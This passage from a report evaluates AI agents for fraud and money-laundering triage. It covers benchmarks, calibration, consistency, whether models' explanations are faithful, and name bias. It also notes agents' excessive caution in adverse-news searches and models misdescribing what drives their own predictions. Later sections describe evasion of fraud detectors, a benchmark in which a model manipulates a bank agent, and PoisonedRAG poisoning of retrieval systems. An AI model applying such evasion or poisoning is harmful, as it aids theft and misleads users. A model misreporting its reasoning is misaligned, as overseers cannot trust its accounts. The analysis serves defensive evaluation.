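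These scores would fall in practice because half of the test payments were fraud, a larger share than among real alerts. On Sparkov, FIA caught 98.4% of the frauds and wrongly flagged about 6 of the 250 legitimate payments, or 2.4%. In the earlier example of a bank with 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real, FIA would flag about 886 frauds and 240 legitimate payments at the same error rates. Its precision would be 79%, compared with 98% in the test. Actual precision would probably be lower still, because the legitimate payments among a bank's alerts already look suspicious, whereas the researchers chose the legitimate payments in the test at random.

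In another, more useful test, a separate fraud model scored about 500,000 payments, and FIA investigated the 1,500 closest to the threshold. This raised recall for the whole system from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD, and reduced false alarms. The first model had scored the additional frauds just below the threshold, so an agent that received only alerts would have missed them. The gain is in crime detected, although the crimes were simulated. Each investigation used more than 200,000 tokens.

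The quality of FIA's evidence is less certain. The team had no fraud expert, so it used Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the evidence. The two models rated all of it relevant, but only 65 to 76% as adding new information.

For money laundering, the best test on real cases uses cryptocurrency, because the Ethereum blockchain is a public record of transfers. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5.05 million transfers surrounding 24 security incidents from 2018 to 2025. An agent starts with a few transfers known to belong to a case. It can look up accounts and transactions, follow money through currency swaps, and check whether a payment has split into several smaller ones. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case, and *AMLBench* compares this list with labels from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering.

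Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra once on each case, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries. On average, precision was 81% and recall was 60%. The results varied enormously between cases, as these six examples show:

| Case | Labelled laundering transfers | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 129 | 112 | 100% | 87% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
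| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

The average recall of 60% counts each case equally, so a case with 20 laundering transfers has the same weight as Upbit, which has 431,719. Across all 24 cases, the agent found about 12,000 of 691,539 labelled transfers, less than 2%. Nearly all the missed transfers belong to PlusToken, Bybit and Upbit. In each of these, the agent looked at fewer than 2.5% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. The limit on queries cannot fully explain this, since the agent stopped after 34 of its 50 rounds on Upbit.

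In smaller cases, the agent more often saw the right transfers but left them out. In the BadgerDAO case, it saw all 189 laundering transfers but submitted only six transfers. Only one of the six was correct, and that was the clue the agent had started with. Some omissions were more reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 labelled transfers that the agent saw but left out moved no money.

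Astra did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at this final selection. On Bybit, Astra submitted about half of the relevant transfers it had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol saw slightly more relevant transfers but submitted fewer than 5% of them.

An investigator could find such an agent useful, since in a typical case about 95% of the transfers it submitted were correct. But AMLBench tests how well an agent traces money after someone has discovered a crime, not how well it triages alerts. A bank's agent would also find it harder to follow the money, because a bank usually cannot see what happens to money after it reaches another bank.

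An ICLR 2026 paper, *Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification*, examines the narrower task of naming the type of laundering. The model reads an account's transactions and chooses one of three labels. Structuring means splitting money into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules, layering means moving it around to hide where it came from, and integration means bringing it back into the ordinary economy. A single language model got 22.89% right, which is worse than guessing at random among the three.

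The researchers then used two models in sequence. The first identified integration cases with 99.67% accuracy. The second, trained with rewards for correct answers, separated layering from structuring with 70.50% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall accuracy was 72.24%, 7 to 12 points higher than conventional models. A correct label could help an analyst write up the case, but the task has no "not laundering" option, so these results also don't measure how well the models triage alerts.

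The evidence on adverse-news searches comes from a vendor, Taktile. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) tested eight language models on 47 real businesses, including some with fraud convictions or sanctions. Compliance specialists had labelled each business in nine categories of adverse news. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 87.7%, and its searches took about 1.3 minutes and cost about $1 per business. Ahn and colleagues estimate that a human search takes about 30 minutes and costs $30.

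Most of the agents' mistakes came from excessive caution. In 69% of false positives, the agent had found real but marginal evidence, such as an old story or an unproven allegation. The researchers found no invented sources. Small changes in the instructions affected the results as much as the choice of model did. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify "regulatory and financial crime risks" gave an F1 of 87.1%, while asking it to "research adverse media" gave 77.1%. When three of the agents searched for every business three times, their verdicts were consistent in only 71 to 83% of cases.

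Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest F1, at 90.3%, but its reported precision of 66.7% and recall of 43.8% in the same setup give an F1 of 53%. KYBench does not penalise an agent for reporting adverse news that the specialists missed, but this cannot explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 Pro's F1 would have reached only about 70% even if all its false positives had been genuine discoveries.

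Ahn and colleagues also say that a bank could cut analysts' workload by 93% by sending them only the 6.7% of cases in which the agent is unsure. In a set of 47 businesses, 6.7% is about three, which is far too few to show that a bank can safely leave the rest to the agent.

### When past decisions serve as the right answers

Banks have many old alerts that analysts have already decided, and these are convenient for testing an agent. Hawk's *Can Agentic AI Investigate AML Alerts With the Same Rigor* describes how Alviere tested Hawk's agent by comparing its output with Alviere analysts' earlier decisions on the same alerts, which covered three months and four lines of business. According to Hawk, the agent escalated every alert that the analysts had confirmed as suspicious and recommended closing 98% of those they had dismissed as false.

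FinTech Global takes this to mean that "no real risk slipped through unnoticed". The test cannot support that claim, because it measures how well the agent's decisions match the analysts'. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert about a real launderer and the agent closed it too, the test counts that closure as correct. FinTech Global also doesn't say how many alerts there were, so it is unclear how many confirmed cases "every" refers to.

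Suppose a company has 1,000 old alerts, of which 100 involve laundering. Its analysts escalated 60 of those and wrongly closed the other 40, along with all 900 harmless alerts. The company now tests three agents against the analysts' decisions:

| What the agent does | Agreement on escalated alerts | Agreement on closed alerts | Laundering cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision | 100% | 100% | 60 of 100 |
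| Also escalates 20 laundering cases that the analysts missed | 100% | 98% | 80 of 100 |
| Also escalates 20 harmless alerts | 100% | 98% | 60 of 100 |

The agent that copies every decision gets a perfect score but misses 40 launderers. If an agent finds 20 of those launderers, it scores lower, and gets the same score as an agent that only wastes the analysts' time. Hawk's 98% could come from an agent that finds more launderers or from one that wastes time.

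Hawk reports that its agent also flagged other alerts that were "genuinely suspicious". If so, Alviere's analysts had missed suspicious activity, and their decisions were an unreliable standard for judging the agent. The agent may well have missed other cases for the same reasons as the analysts, since Alviere built the agent's workflow around its own existing policies so that the agent would investigate in the same way.

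KYBench handles part of this problem better, because Ahn and colleagues checked the additional news that agents found and gave them credit when it was genuine. But if both the specialists and the agents missed a piece of adverse news, the scores still don't reflect it.

Alviere could learn more by asking experienced investigators to re-examine a random sample of the alerts that both the analysts and the agent had closed, without telling them about the earlier decisions. Any laundering they found would give a rough idea of how much went undetected in the original test. The investigators could still be wrong, but the agent would no longer be judged against decisions that nobody had checked.

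## Whether confidence scores, explanations and repeated answers can be relied on

Ahn and colleagues' idea of sending analysts only the cases in which an agent is unsure works only if the agent is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. A bank that automatically closes low-scoring alerts takes a similar risk, because nobody will look at those alerts again. Both approaches can fail on ordinary cases, even when no offender is trying to mislead the model.

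### When a score of 2% does not mean 2%

A risk score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that 80% of the alerts scored 0.8 involve laundering. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a bank sorts past alerts into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that really involved laundering. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

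ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share of bad cases in group m − average score in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of alerts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 100 involve laundering:

| Alerts in group | Average score | Share that is laundering | Laundering cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 5% | 40 | 3 points |
| 150 | 40% | 20% | 30 | 20 points |
| 50 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 30 points |

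ECE = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.069

A bank can miss much of the laundering in its queue even when the average gap is only 7 points. If it automatically closes every alert in the first group, it would expect from the scores to close 16 laundering cases by mistake, but it would actually close 40, which is 40% of all the laundering in the queue. Errors in this group do the most damage, even though its gap is the smallest, because it is by far the largest group and nobody reviews it. A bank that wants to close alerts automatically has to measure the error rate below its closing threshold, because ECE is an average across all alerts and can obscure that rate.

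ECE can also be low for a useless score. If the model gave all 1,000 alerts a score of 10%, its ECE would be zero, but the bank couldn't use the score to tell one alert from another. Similarly, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model that is always highly confident can have a low ECE if most of its answers happen to be right.

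A fraud detector's confidence scores tend to be less reliable on data where it makes more mistakes, which is where a bank most needs them. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a detector in ten set-ups and measured its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after a standard correction to its scores. In set-ups where the detector ranked cases well, with an AUROC of at least 0.94, its ECE was 0.09 or less. Where its AUROC fell below 0.88, its ECE was between 0.18 and 0.37.

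Most of the evidence on language models' confidence scores comes from tasks other than fraud and money-laundering detection, and Gabani notes that even a 500-case evaluation of the FAA Framework did not focus on calibration. In general tests of open models, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared commercial models on proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, Claude Opus 4.5's by 5 points and Gemini 3.1's by 12. A bank that switches models would therefore have to recheck its confidence thresholds.

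A bank can correct its scores if it has enough cases with known outcomes. One method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The bank chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of cases it kept out of training. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) applied this to a tree-based detector of money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector caught about 82% of known mules in testing, and 89% of the accounts it flagged in production turned out to be mules. The production figure covers only accounts above the threshold, so it doesn't show how many mules scored below it. A bank would need to know that before closing alerts automatically.

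Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the same alerts stay at the bottom of the queue. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), a similar correction cut expected calibration error from 0.325 to 0.164 but made the confidence scores only slightly more useful for identifying wrong answers.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

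A system can also abstain from cases in which it is not confident and pass them to a person. A higher confidence threshold means fewer automatic mistakes but more work for analysts.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on mortgage applications. Models searched bank statements for particular kinds of transaction and rated each match from 1 to 5, and software kept only those rated 5. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of questions with at least one wrongly listed transaction fell from 36.7% to 29.3%, but the share with a missed transaction rose from zero to 3.3%. With GPT-5.5, the share with a missed transaction rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. Missing more transactions in order to list fewer wrong ones might be acceptable to a mortgage lender but might not be to a bank looking for laundering. The prompt that asked for ratings also told the models to reason aloud, which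 the original prompt had forbidden, so the ratings may not account for the whole change.

Conformal methods set the threshold in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a bank wants to close no more than 5% of laundering cases by mistake, and it has 199 past laundering cases that it did not use to train the model:

1. The model scores the 199 cases, and the bank sorts them from lowest to highest.
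2. The bank takes the tenth-lowest score as its threshold.
3. It closes new alerts that score below the threshold and passes all others to analysts.

If a new laundering case comes from the same population as the old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking. Only 10 of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance of wrongly closing the case is 10/200, or 5%. In a queue with 100 laundering cases, the bank would expect to wrongly close about five. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the bank could then close very few alerts.

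The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble old ones. An offender who learns what scores low can shape every new transaction to score low too. If the bank keeps using the threshold from its old cases, it could close far more than 5% of laundering cases without noticing. Drift can break the guarantee in the same way. The 199 cases also include only launderers the bank caught. If the ones it missed look more ordinary, as seems likely, the real error rate is above 5% from the start.

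### Asking the same question again

If a model gives different answers to the same alert, the bank at least has a warning that the case is doubtful. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave models 50 synthetic compliance alerts and tools to check sanctions lists, customer profiles and risk scores. The models had to dismiss, investigate or escalate each alert. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, Claude Opus 4 on 72% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 68%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made the same decision in all eight runs on every alert.

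These figures are approximate because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read a decision. They also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all runs match is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) and 43% for eight.

Newer models appear more consistent, but average agreement can understate how many cases receive conflicting decisions. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 50 compliance alerts and 50 problems with financial data. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's matched the most common decision for the case. But a case in which only two of the three runs agree still counts as 67% agreement, so Terra's decisions could have differed between runs on up to 15% of cases, and Sonnet's on up to 17%.

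The models also reached the same decision after different look-ups. On average, only 52% of Terra's runs and 45% of Sonnet's matched the most common sequence of look-ups, including their inputs and results. In three runs on one data problem, Sonnet worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently. One search found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. Sonnet escalated the problem every time, so a reviewer who saw only the decision would not know that one run had found no precedent to support it.

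Banks can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found complete consistency on financial tasks at a temperature of 0, but at 0.2 the consistency of answers based on retrieved documents fell to between 25% and 75%. But when Khatchadourian set the temperature to 0, Gemini 2.0 Flash's decisions still varied on about a third of the alerts. Some models, including GPT-5.5, don't let customers change the setting.

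Consistent answers can still be wrong. Toles and colleagues asked each mortgage question about two different sets of documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first version wrong, it got the second wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it got the first right. Most of its errors therefore came from persistent misunderstandings, such as assuming that every wire transfer is international. Taking a majority vote over several runs would not fix a mistake that the model makes every time. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that uncertainty measures based on competing answers also miss such mistakes.

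The order of the information might also change the answer. Torres and colleagues describe a test that reorders equivalent transactions and checks whether the recommendation stays the same, but they report no result.

### Whether the reasons explain the decision

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can correctly describe what influences their own predictions. Four small open models estimated a probability for each row of data on company bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models whether each column had a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction.

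They compared these descriptions with SHAP values, which measure how much each column actually changes a prediction. The software starts with typical values in every column, swaps in the real values one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. A column's effect can depend on which real values are already in place, so the software repeats the process in several orders and averages the changes. If higher values in a column tended to raise the prediction, the researchers counted its effect as positive.

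Random guessing would match the SHAP result a third of the time. When the researchers also asked for a brief explanation, the best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched the SHAP result for 57% of columns on average, and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, for 29%. The models were often wrong even on the three columns that mattered most. In the bankruptcy data, Qwen and Mistral each labelled the effect of their most influential column as positive when it was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models base their answers on words in the column names, such as "profit", but they did not test this by hiding the names.

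The experiment may understate what better models can do. These models predicted bankruptcy only slightly better than chance, so they may have had no stable pattern to describe. The researchers also asked the models about columns in general, and a model might explain a single decision more accurately. Still, a bank should not treat a model's stated reason as a record of how it reached its decision. AlMarri and colleagues list anti-money-laundering work among the uses that need safeguards before deployment. Checking every alert with SHAP would take a lot of computation, since the method took about 440 model calls for a single loan.

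### What evidence and counterfactual checks add

Torres and colleagues tested decisions and reasons together in their system for triaging money-laundering alerts. Each piece of evidence has an ID, and a program checks that the model cites real IDs and that amounts and dates match the records. If any check fails, the program sends the answer back for correction.

In its counterfactual checks, the system might remove a fact from the case, such as a link to a high-risk account or a sign that someone has split up deposits, and run the case again. If the model named that fact as central, its recommendation and reasons should change. The system can also remove a document that the model cited, and the model should then stop citing it and adjust its reasoning. A model that would have escalated the alert without this evidence is likely to fail these checks, however persuasive its original explanation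 was.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid citations | Invented policy | Wrong figures or dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Tree-based model | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Graph model | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 62% | 14% | 11% |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 96% | 5% | 6% |
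| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 98% | 2% | 3% |

The language model alone did worse than both trained conventional models. Retrieved evidence raised its F1 from 0.41 to 0.59, and counterfactual checks raised it to 0.62. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the full system responded as expected 76% of the time, versus 57% with retrieval alone. The remaining 24% are not all failures, because a recommendation based on several facts may still be correct without one of them.

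The data are synthetic. The main dataset has more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, which its creators generated from a statistical model of confidential data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The other main source is a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents themselves and generated summaries of past cases to stand in for investigators' notes. They sensibly tested on later alerts where the data included dates, and kept test cases out of the retrieval store. But their documents are probably much tidier than a real bank's files.

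The paper also omits details needed to trust its exact figures: the names of the language models, the size of the test set, any margins of error, and separate results for each dataset. The counterfactual checks may have used an extra scoring model trained on labelled alerts, which could account for some of their benefit. The paper also describes a program that rejects invented citations in every language-model system, which is inconsistent with its result that 38% of the citations from the model working alone were invalid.

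The gain from retrieval is easier to believe than the gain from counterfactual checks. It is six times as large, and retrieval also helped greatly in the FinFRE-RAG tests. Counterfactual checks improved F1 by 0.03, which could be chance.

The low rates of invented evidence also need careful interpretation, because a program can easily detect a citation to a document that does not exist, but less easily a real document that does not support the claim. The study counts a sentence as supported if the names and numbers in it appear in the cited evidence, so a sentence that reversed who paid whom could pass. In the Ethereum cases that Fu and colleagues studied, the agent's mistakes were of the kind that is harder to detect. The transfers it wrongly submitted were real, but the labels did not connect them to the crime.

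Language models can invent material much more often outside financial crime. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports a small test in which 12 of 40 answers to questions about a collection of documents contained invented material. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources.

### Customers with foreign names

A model may also make more mistakes about some customers than others. The closest evidence comes from a study on mortgages, in which Toles and colleagues added deposits from named people to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. They picked 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the same names were in Latin letters.

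The deposits had no true origin, so these answers are not strictly errors, but a name alone changed the result. In a laundering investigation, a wrong belief that money came from abroad could make an honest customer look riskier. Keeping only answers with the highest confidence rating narrowed the average gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 percentage points.

Toles and colleagues also tested payments that mentioned hawala or similar informal transfer systems, which many low-income migrant workers use to send money home. On questions unrelated to foreign payments, Gemini was 23 points more likely to list these payments than payments through foreign apps such as Alipay, while Claude was 7 points less likely. The experiment used only a few questions, so these differences are uncertain.

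No published study seems to have tested how a customer's name, nationality or dialect affects a language model's triage of laundering alerts. Studies of other tasks suggest that the effect would depend heavily on the case. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models fill in blanks with one of two first names, and found that their preferences varied greatly from sentence to sentence. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that bias largely disappeared when the urgency of a call was clear but emerged when it was ambiguous. If the same is true of laundering alerts, the risk of bias is greatest in ambiguous cases, where banks most want help.

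Good overall calibration would not rule this out. Suppose 1,000 alerts all score 10%, half for customers with English names and half for customers with Arabic names. If 15% of the first half and 5% of the second involve laundering, the overall rate is 10% and the ECE is zero. The bank would be too suspicious of the customers with Arabic names and not suspicious enough of the others, and it would find out only by measuring calibration separately for each group.

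## How offenders learn what a detector lets through

Offenders look for payments that a detector will miss. They rarely see a risk score, but they see what happens to each payment and can change the next one accordingly.

### What a decision gives away

If a payment goes through, the thief knows that this amount, sent to this recipient at this time, was acceptable. If the bank declines it, the thief learns that something about it looked too suspicious, but not what. A delay suggests that the payment's risk score fell in between and that the bank wants a further check.

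In card testing, a thief with a batch of stolen card numbers makes small payments to find out which cards still work. The same payments show what kind of payment the detector accepts. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) cites FBI and Federal Trade Commission reports that put 2025 losses from fraud of every kind at roughly $16 billion to $18 billion. Losses from the trial payments alone would be a poor measure of how much card testing matters, because its main use is to prepare larger thefts.

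Launderers can start structuring cash deposits without probing, because the limit above which banks must report them is public. But banks also look for customers who keep depositing just under the limit, and they don't publish the rules they use to find them. A launderer may have to discover those rules by trial and error.

Launderers get slower and less reliable feedback than card thieves. A bank usually lets a transfer through and investigates later, so an accepted transfer may already be in an analyst's queue. If the bank files a report, it is not allowed to tell the customer. If it closes the account months later, any of the many transfers the launderer has made by then could have been the reason.

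### Searching for a hidden limit

Imagine a bank that declines every payment above one secret limit, somewhere between 0 and 10,000, and checks nothing else. An offender tries 5,000. If the payment goes through, the limit must be between 5,000 and 10,000, so the next trial is 7,500. Each answer halves the range, and after n answers

remaining range = 10,000 / 2ⁿ

Ten answers leave a range of 10,000/1,024, or about 9.8.

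This search fails if the rule also depends on the account's history. Suppose the limit is 9,000 on the account's total for the day. The first payment of 5,000 goes through, which leaves room for only 4,000 more. The offender doesn't know this and tries 7,500, then 6,250, and the bank declines both. The next seven trials fail too. The offender wrongly concludes that the limit is just above 5,000, and the account now has nine refusals in a row.

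A velocity check, which counts payments or attempts within a short period, would probably stop the search well before the ninth refusal. The offender could use a new account for each trial, but the accounts would differ in age and usual spending, so a result from one might not hold for another. If the accounts share a device, an address or a recipient, the bank can link them and block them all.

Some attacks extend the halving method to records with many columns. In *Boundary on the Table* (2025), Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues change a record at random until the model's verdict flips. They then repeatedly halve the distance between the last record with the old verdict and the first with the new one. Finally, they move each column back towards its original value as long as the new verdict holds. They report success rates above 90% on models ranging from conventional classifiers to systems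 built on language models.

Kazoom and colleagues say that the attack needs few trials per record, but it may need more in practice. It concentrates on the columns with the largest SHAP values, and calculating those can take hundreds of extra calls to the model. A fraudster also can't directly edit some columns, such as a customer's average spending.

### Rehearsing on a copy

An offender who can run only a few trials against a bank's detector can test payments on a surrogate model that imitates it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) classes this as a transfer-based attack, because it works only if payments that get past the surrogate also get past the real detector. Some attackers combine the two approaches, using the real detector's responses to refine payments they tested on the surrogate.

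*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested how well rehearsal works on bank transfers. The simulated attacker has infected a customer's device with malware, and can read a month of past transfers and send new ones. The attacker also trains a surrogate on an old set of transactions from the same bank.

The attacker can freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer. The bank's detector also uses the customer's recent history, such as the number of transfers in the past day and the average amount over the past month. The attacker calculates how each planned transfer would change these figures, enters the result into the surrogate, and drops the transfer if the surrogate flags it.

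The researchers ran the attack on real transfers from 2014 and 2015, with synthetic frauds added, and set each detector to flag the riskiest 1%. They tried three attack plans, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table shows the range of results across these plans for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The "active learning" detector also learns from analysts' feedback.

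| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds missed | Rehearsed frauds missed | Attacks on a victim that the bank detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| System the bank used at the time | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

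The Random Forest missed 4% of ordinary frauds but at least 60% of rehearsed ones, so a good score in ordinary testing was a poor guide to how well it would detect this attacker. It still caught at least one transfer in most attacks, which could be enough to expose the rest. The bank's own system did badly in both tests, so its poor result on rehearsed frauds is due more to its own weakness than to the attack.

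Partial knowledge of the detector hardly helped. Under the plan with 20 transfers, 63% of the rehearsed frauds got past the Random Forest when the attacker knew nothing about it, 57% when the attacker had its training data, and 65% when the attacker knew which columns it used. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector got every transfer through, because the attacker could use the copy to check in advance which ones would fail.

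The main obstacle for an attacker is getting the data. Carminati and colleagues point out that banks guard their transaction records closely, and the attacker in their study also needs malware on each victim's device. The surrogate and the target were trained on data from the same bank, so the results don't show whether data stolen from one bank would help an attacker evade another bank's detector.

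### Learning from live payments

A thief with stolen cards usually has neither a bank's dataset nor the cardholder's history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward.

They divide each payment into three parts, x = (x_c, x_k, x_u). The attacker controls x_c, which includes the amount, and knows x_k, such as fixed details of the card. The attacker can't see x_u, such as the past payments made with the card or at the shop's terminal. The detector returns f(x) = 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it, and the attacker's reward is

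reward = 1 − f(x)

A small neural network takes the known details of a payment and proposes a range of values for the rest. The program draws values from this range, sends the payment, and shifts the range towards values that the detector has accepted. Every trial is a real fraud attempt that either makes money or fails. The attacker has to balance searching for better values against using those that already work, because the bank may block the cards or update its detector.

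The table shows the share of frauds that succeeded, averaged from the start of the attack. In the simulated data, "history hidden" means the attacker neither knows nor controls the columns describing past payments by the customer and at the terminal. In the real card data, half the columns were hidden and another quarter were fixed.

| Detector and data | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
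|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest, simulated, history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, simulated, history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random Forest, simulated, attacker controls every column | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random Forest, real card data | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Neural network, real card data | 88% | 94% | 96% |

Two detectors that perform about equally well in ordinary tests can differ greatly against an attacker who learns. In such tests on the simulated data, the Random Forest missed 18% of frauds and the neural network missed 19%. Thousands of trials gained the attacker little against the Random Forest when the history was hidden, but the neural network soon accepted nearly everything the attacker tried.

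The real card data are limited evidence of what a thief could do, because their columns are anonymised and Lunghi and colleagues assigned them at random to the controlled, known and hidden groups. The simulated thief may have been able to set values that a real thief could not. Half the transactions in every dataset were fraudulent, and the detector stayed the same throughout the 4,000 trials.

*TransXion* (2026) applies a similar idea to laundering. To generate artificial laundering data, a program edits groups of illicit transactions while a trained monitor scores each attempt, and it searches for sequences of edits that lower the score and still make sense as transactions. By contrast, the simulated criminals in *AMLgentex* do not learn from detection and adjust, so a detector that does well on such data has not been tested against an opponent who responds to it. But the program in *TransXion*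 receives a score after every edit, which is far more feedback than a launderer gets from a bank.

A language model could also play the offender. In *FraudBench*, GPT-5.4 Nano plays a caller who tries to manipulate a bank's customer-service agent. The agent can look up customers, change account details, move money and consult 698 internal policy documents. In some scenarios, the caller fails or reveals a disqualifying fact, then makes a different request that would otherwise be acceptable. For example, after a caller admits that some money is another company's payroll, the agent has to remember this when the caller asks for a routine transfer between two accounts with the same owner.

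Pai and Xian ran four agents once on each of 107 scenarios, and the agents handled between 49% and 65% of them safely. An agent could also fail by giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a person, so not all of the other cases were successful thefts. The test measures whether an agent keeps track of suspicious behaviour. It doesn't measure whether a language model can work out a detector's weaknesses by itself, because people wrote the callers' tactics in advance. A language model might need fewer trials than the program in *FRAUD-RLA* because it starts with general knowledge of how banks detect fraud, but that is an inference.

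Most of these experiments attacked conventional detectors, but a bank that uses a language model only to handle alerts still depends on a conventional detector to raise them.

### When missed fraud becomes an example of honest behaviour

Banks retrain their detectors on recent payments. If a fraud gets through and nobody reports it, the bank records it as legitimate, and the next version of the detector learns that such payments are normal. This is a form of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The offender doesn't need access to the bank's database, because the bank adds the wrong label itself.

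*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated such an attack over two months. An attacker chose 30 bank customers, studied their past transfers and used a surrogate to select frauds that resembled the customers' usual behaviour. The surrogate rejected about nine out of ten candidate frauds. After each successful round, the attacker waited for the bank to retrain its detector and then tried larger amounts.

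When the attacker had limited knowledge of the detector, the bank eventually detected fraud against 53 to 91% of the victims. By then the attacker had stolen between €41,995 and €388,342 in total, depending on the detector and on how quickly the amounts rose. Losses were lowest with the active-learning detector, at most €62,549, followed by the Random Forest, at most €105,473. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector was never caught and stole up to about €1 million.

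It is unclear how much of this money came from poisoning. In the limited-knowledge attacks, the missed frauds made up only about 0.01 to 0.02% of the bank's transactions. The attacker also raised the amounts deliberately, so the thefts could have grown even if retraining had changed nothing. Paladini and colleagues would have needed to repeat the attack on a detector retrained without the missed frauds to separate the two effects.

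Cardholders' complaints eventually correct many wrong labels, but a laundering transfer may stay permanently recorded as legitimate. Wrong labels could also affect the weekly rule updates in SR-Fraud, because Tan and colleagues test new rules against past outcomes. If those outcomes include unreported frauds labelled as legitimate, a rule that catches them would appear to raise false alarms, and the system might reject it. This is an inference from the design, since Tan and colleagues did not test for this effect.

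With retrieval, a wrong label can influence decisions as soon as the case enters the store, before the bank retrains anything.

The best-known measurement of this kind of attack comes from general question answering. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in a collection of 2.68 million documents. Each text had to be similar enough to a chosen question for the system to retrieve it, and had to lead the model to a chosen wrong answer. With five planted texts per question, the model gave that answer 97% of the time on one set of questions, even though the attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model.

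The size of the collection offered little protection because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones.

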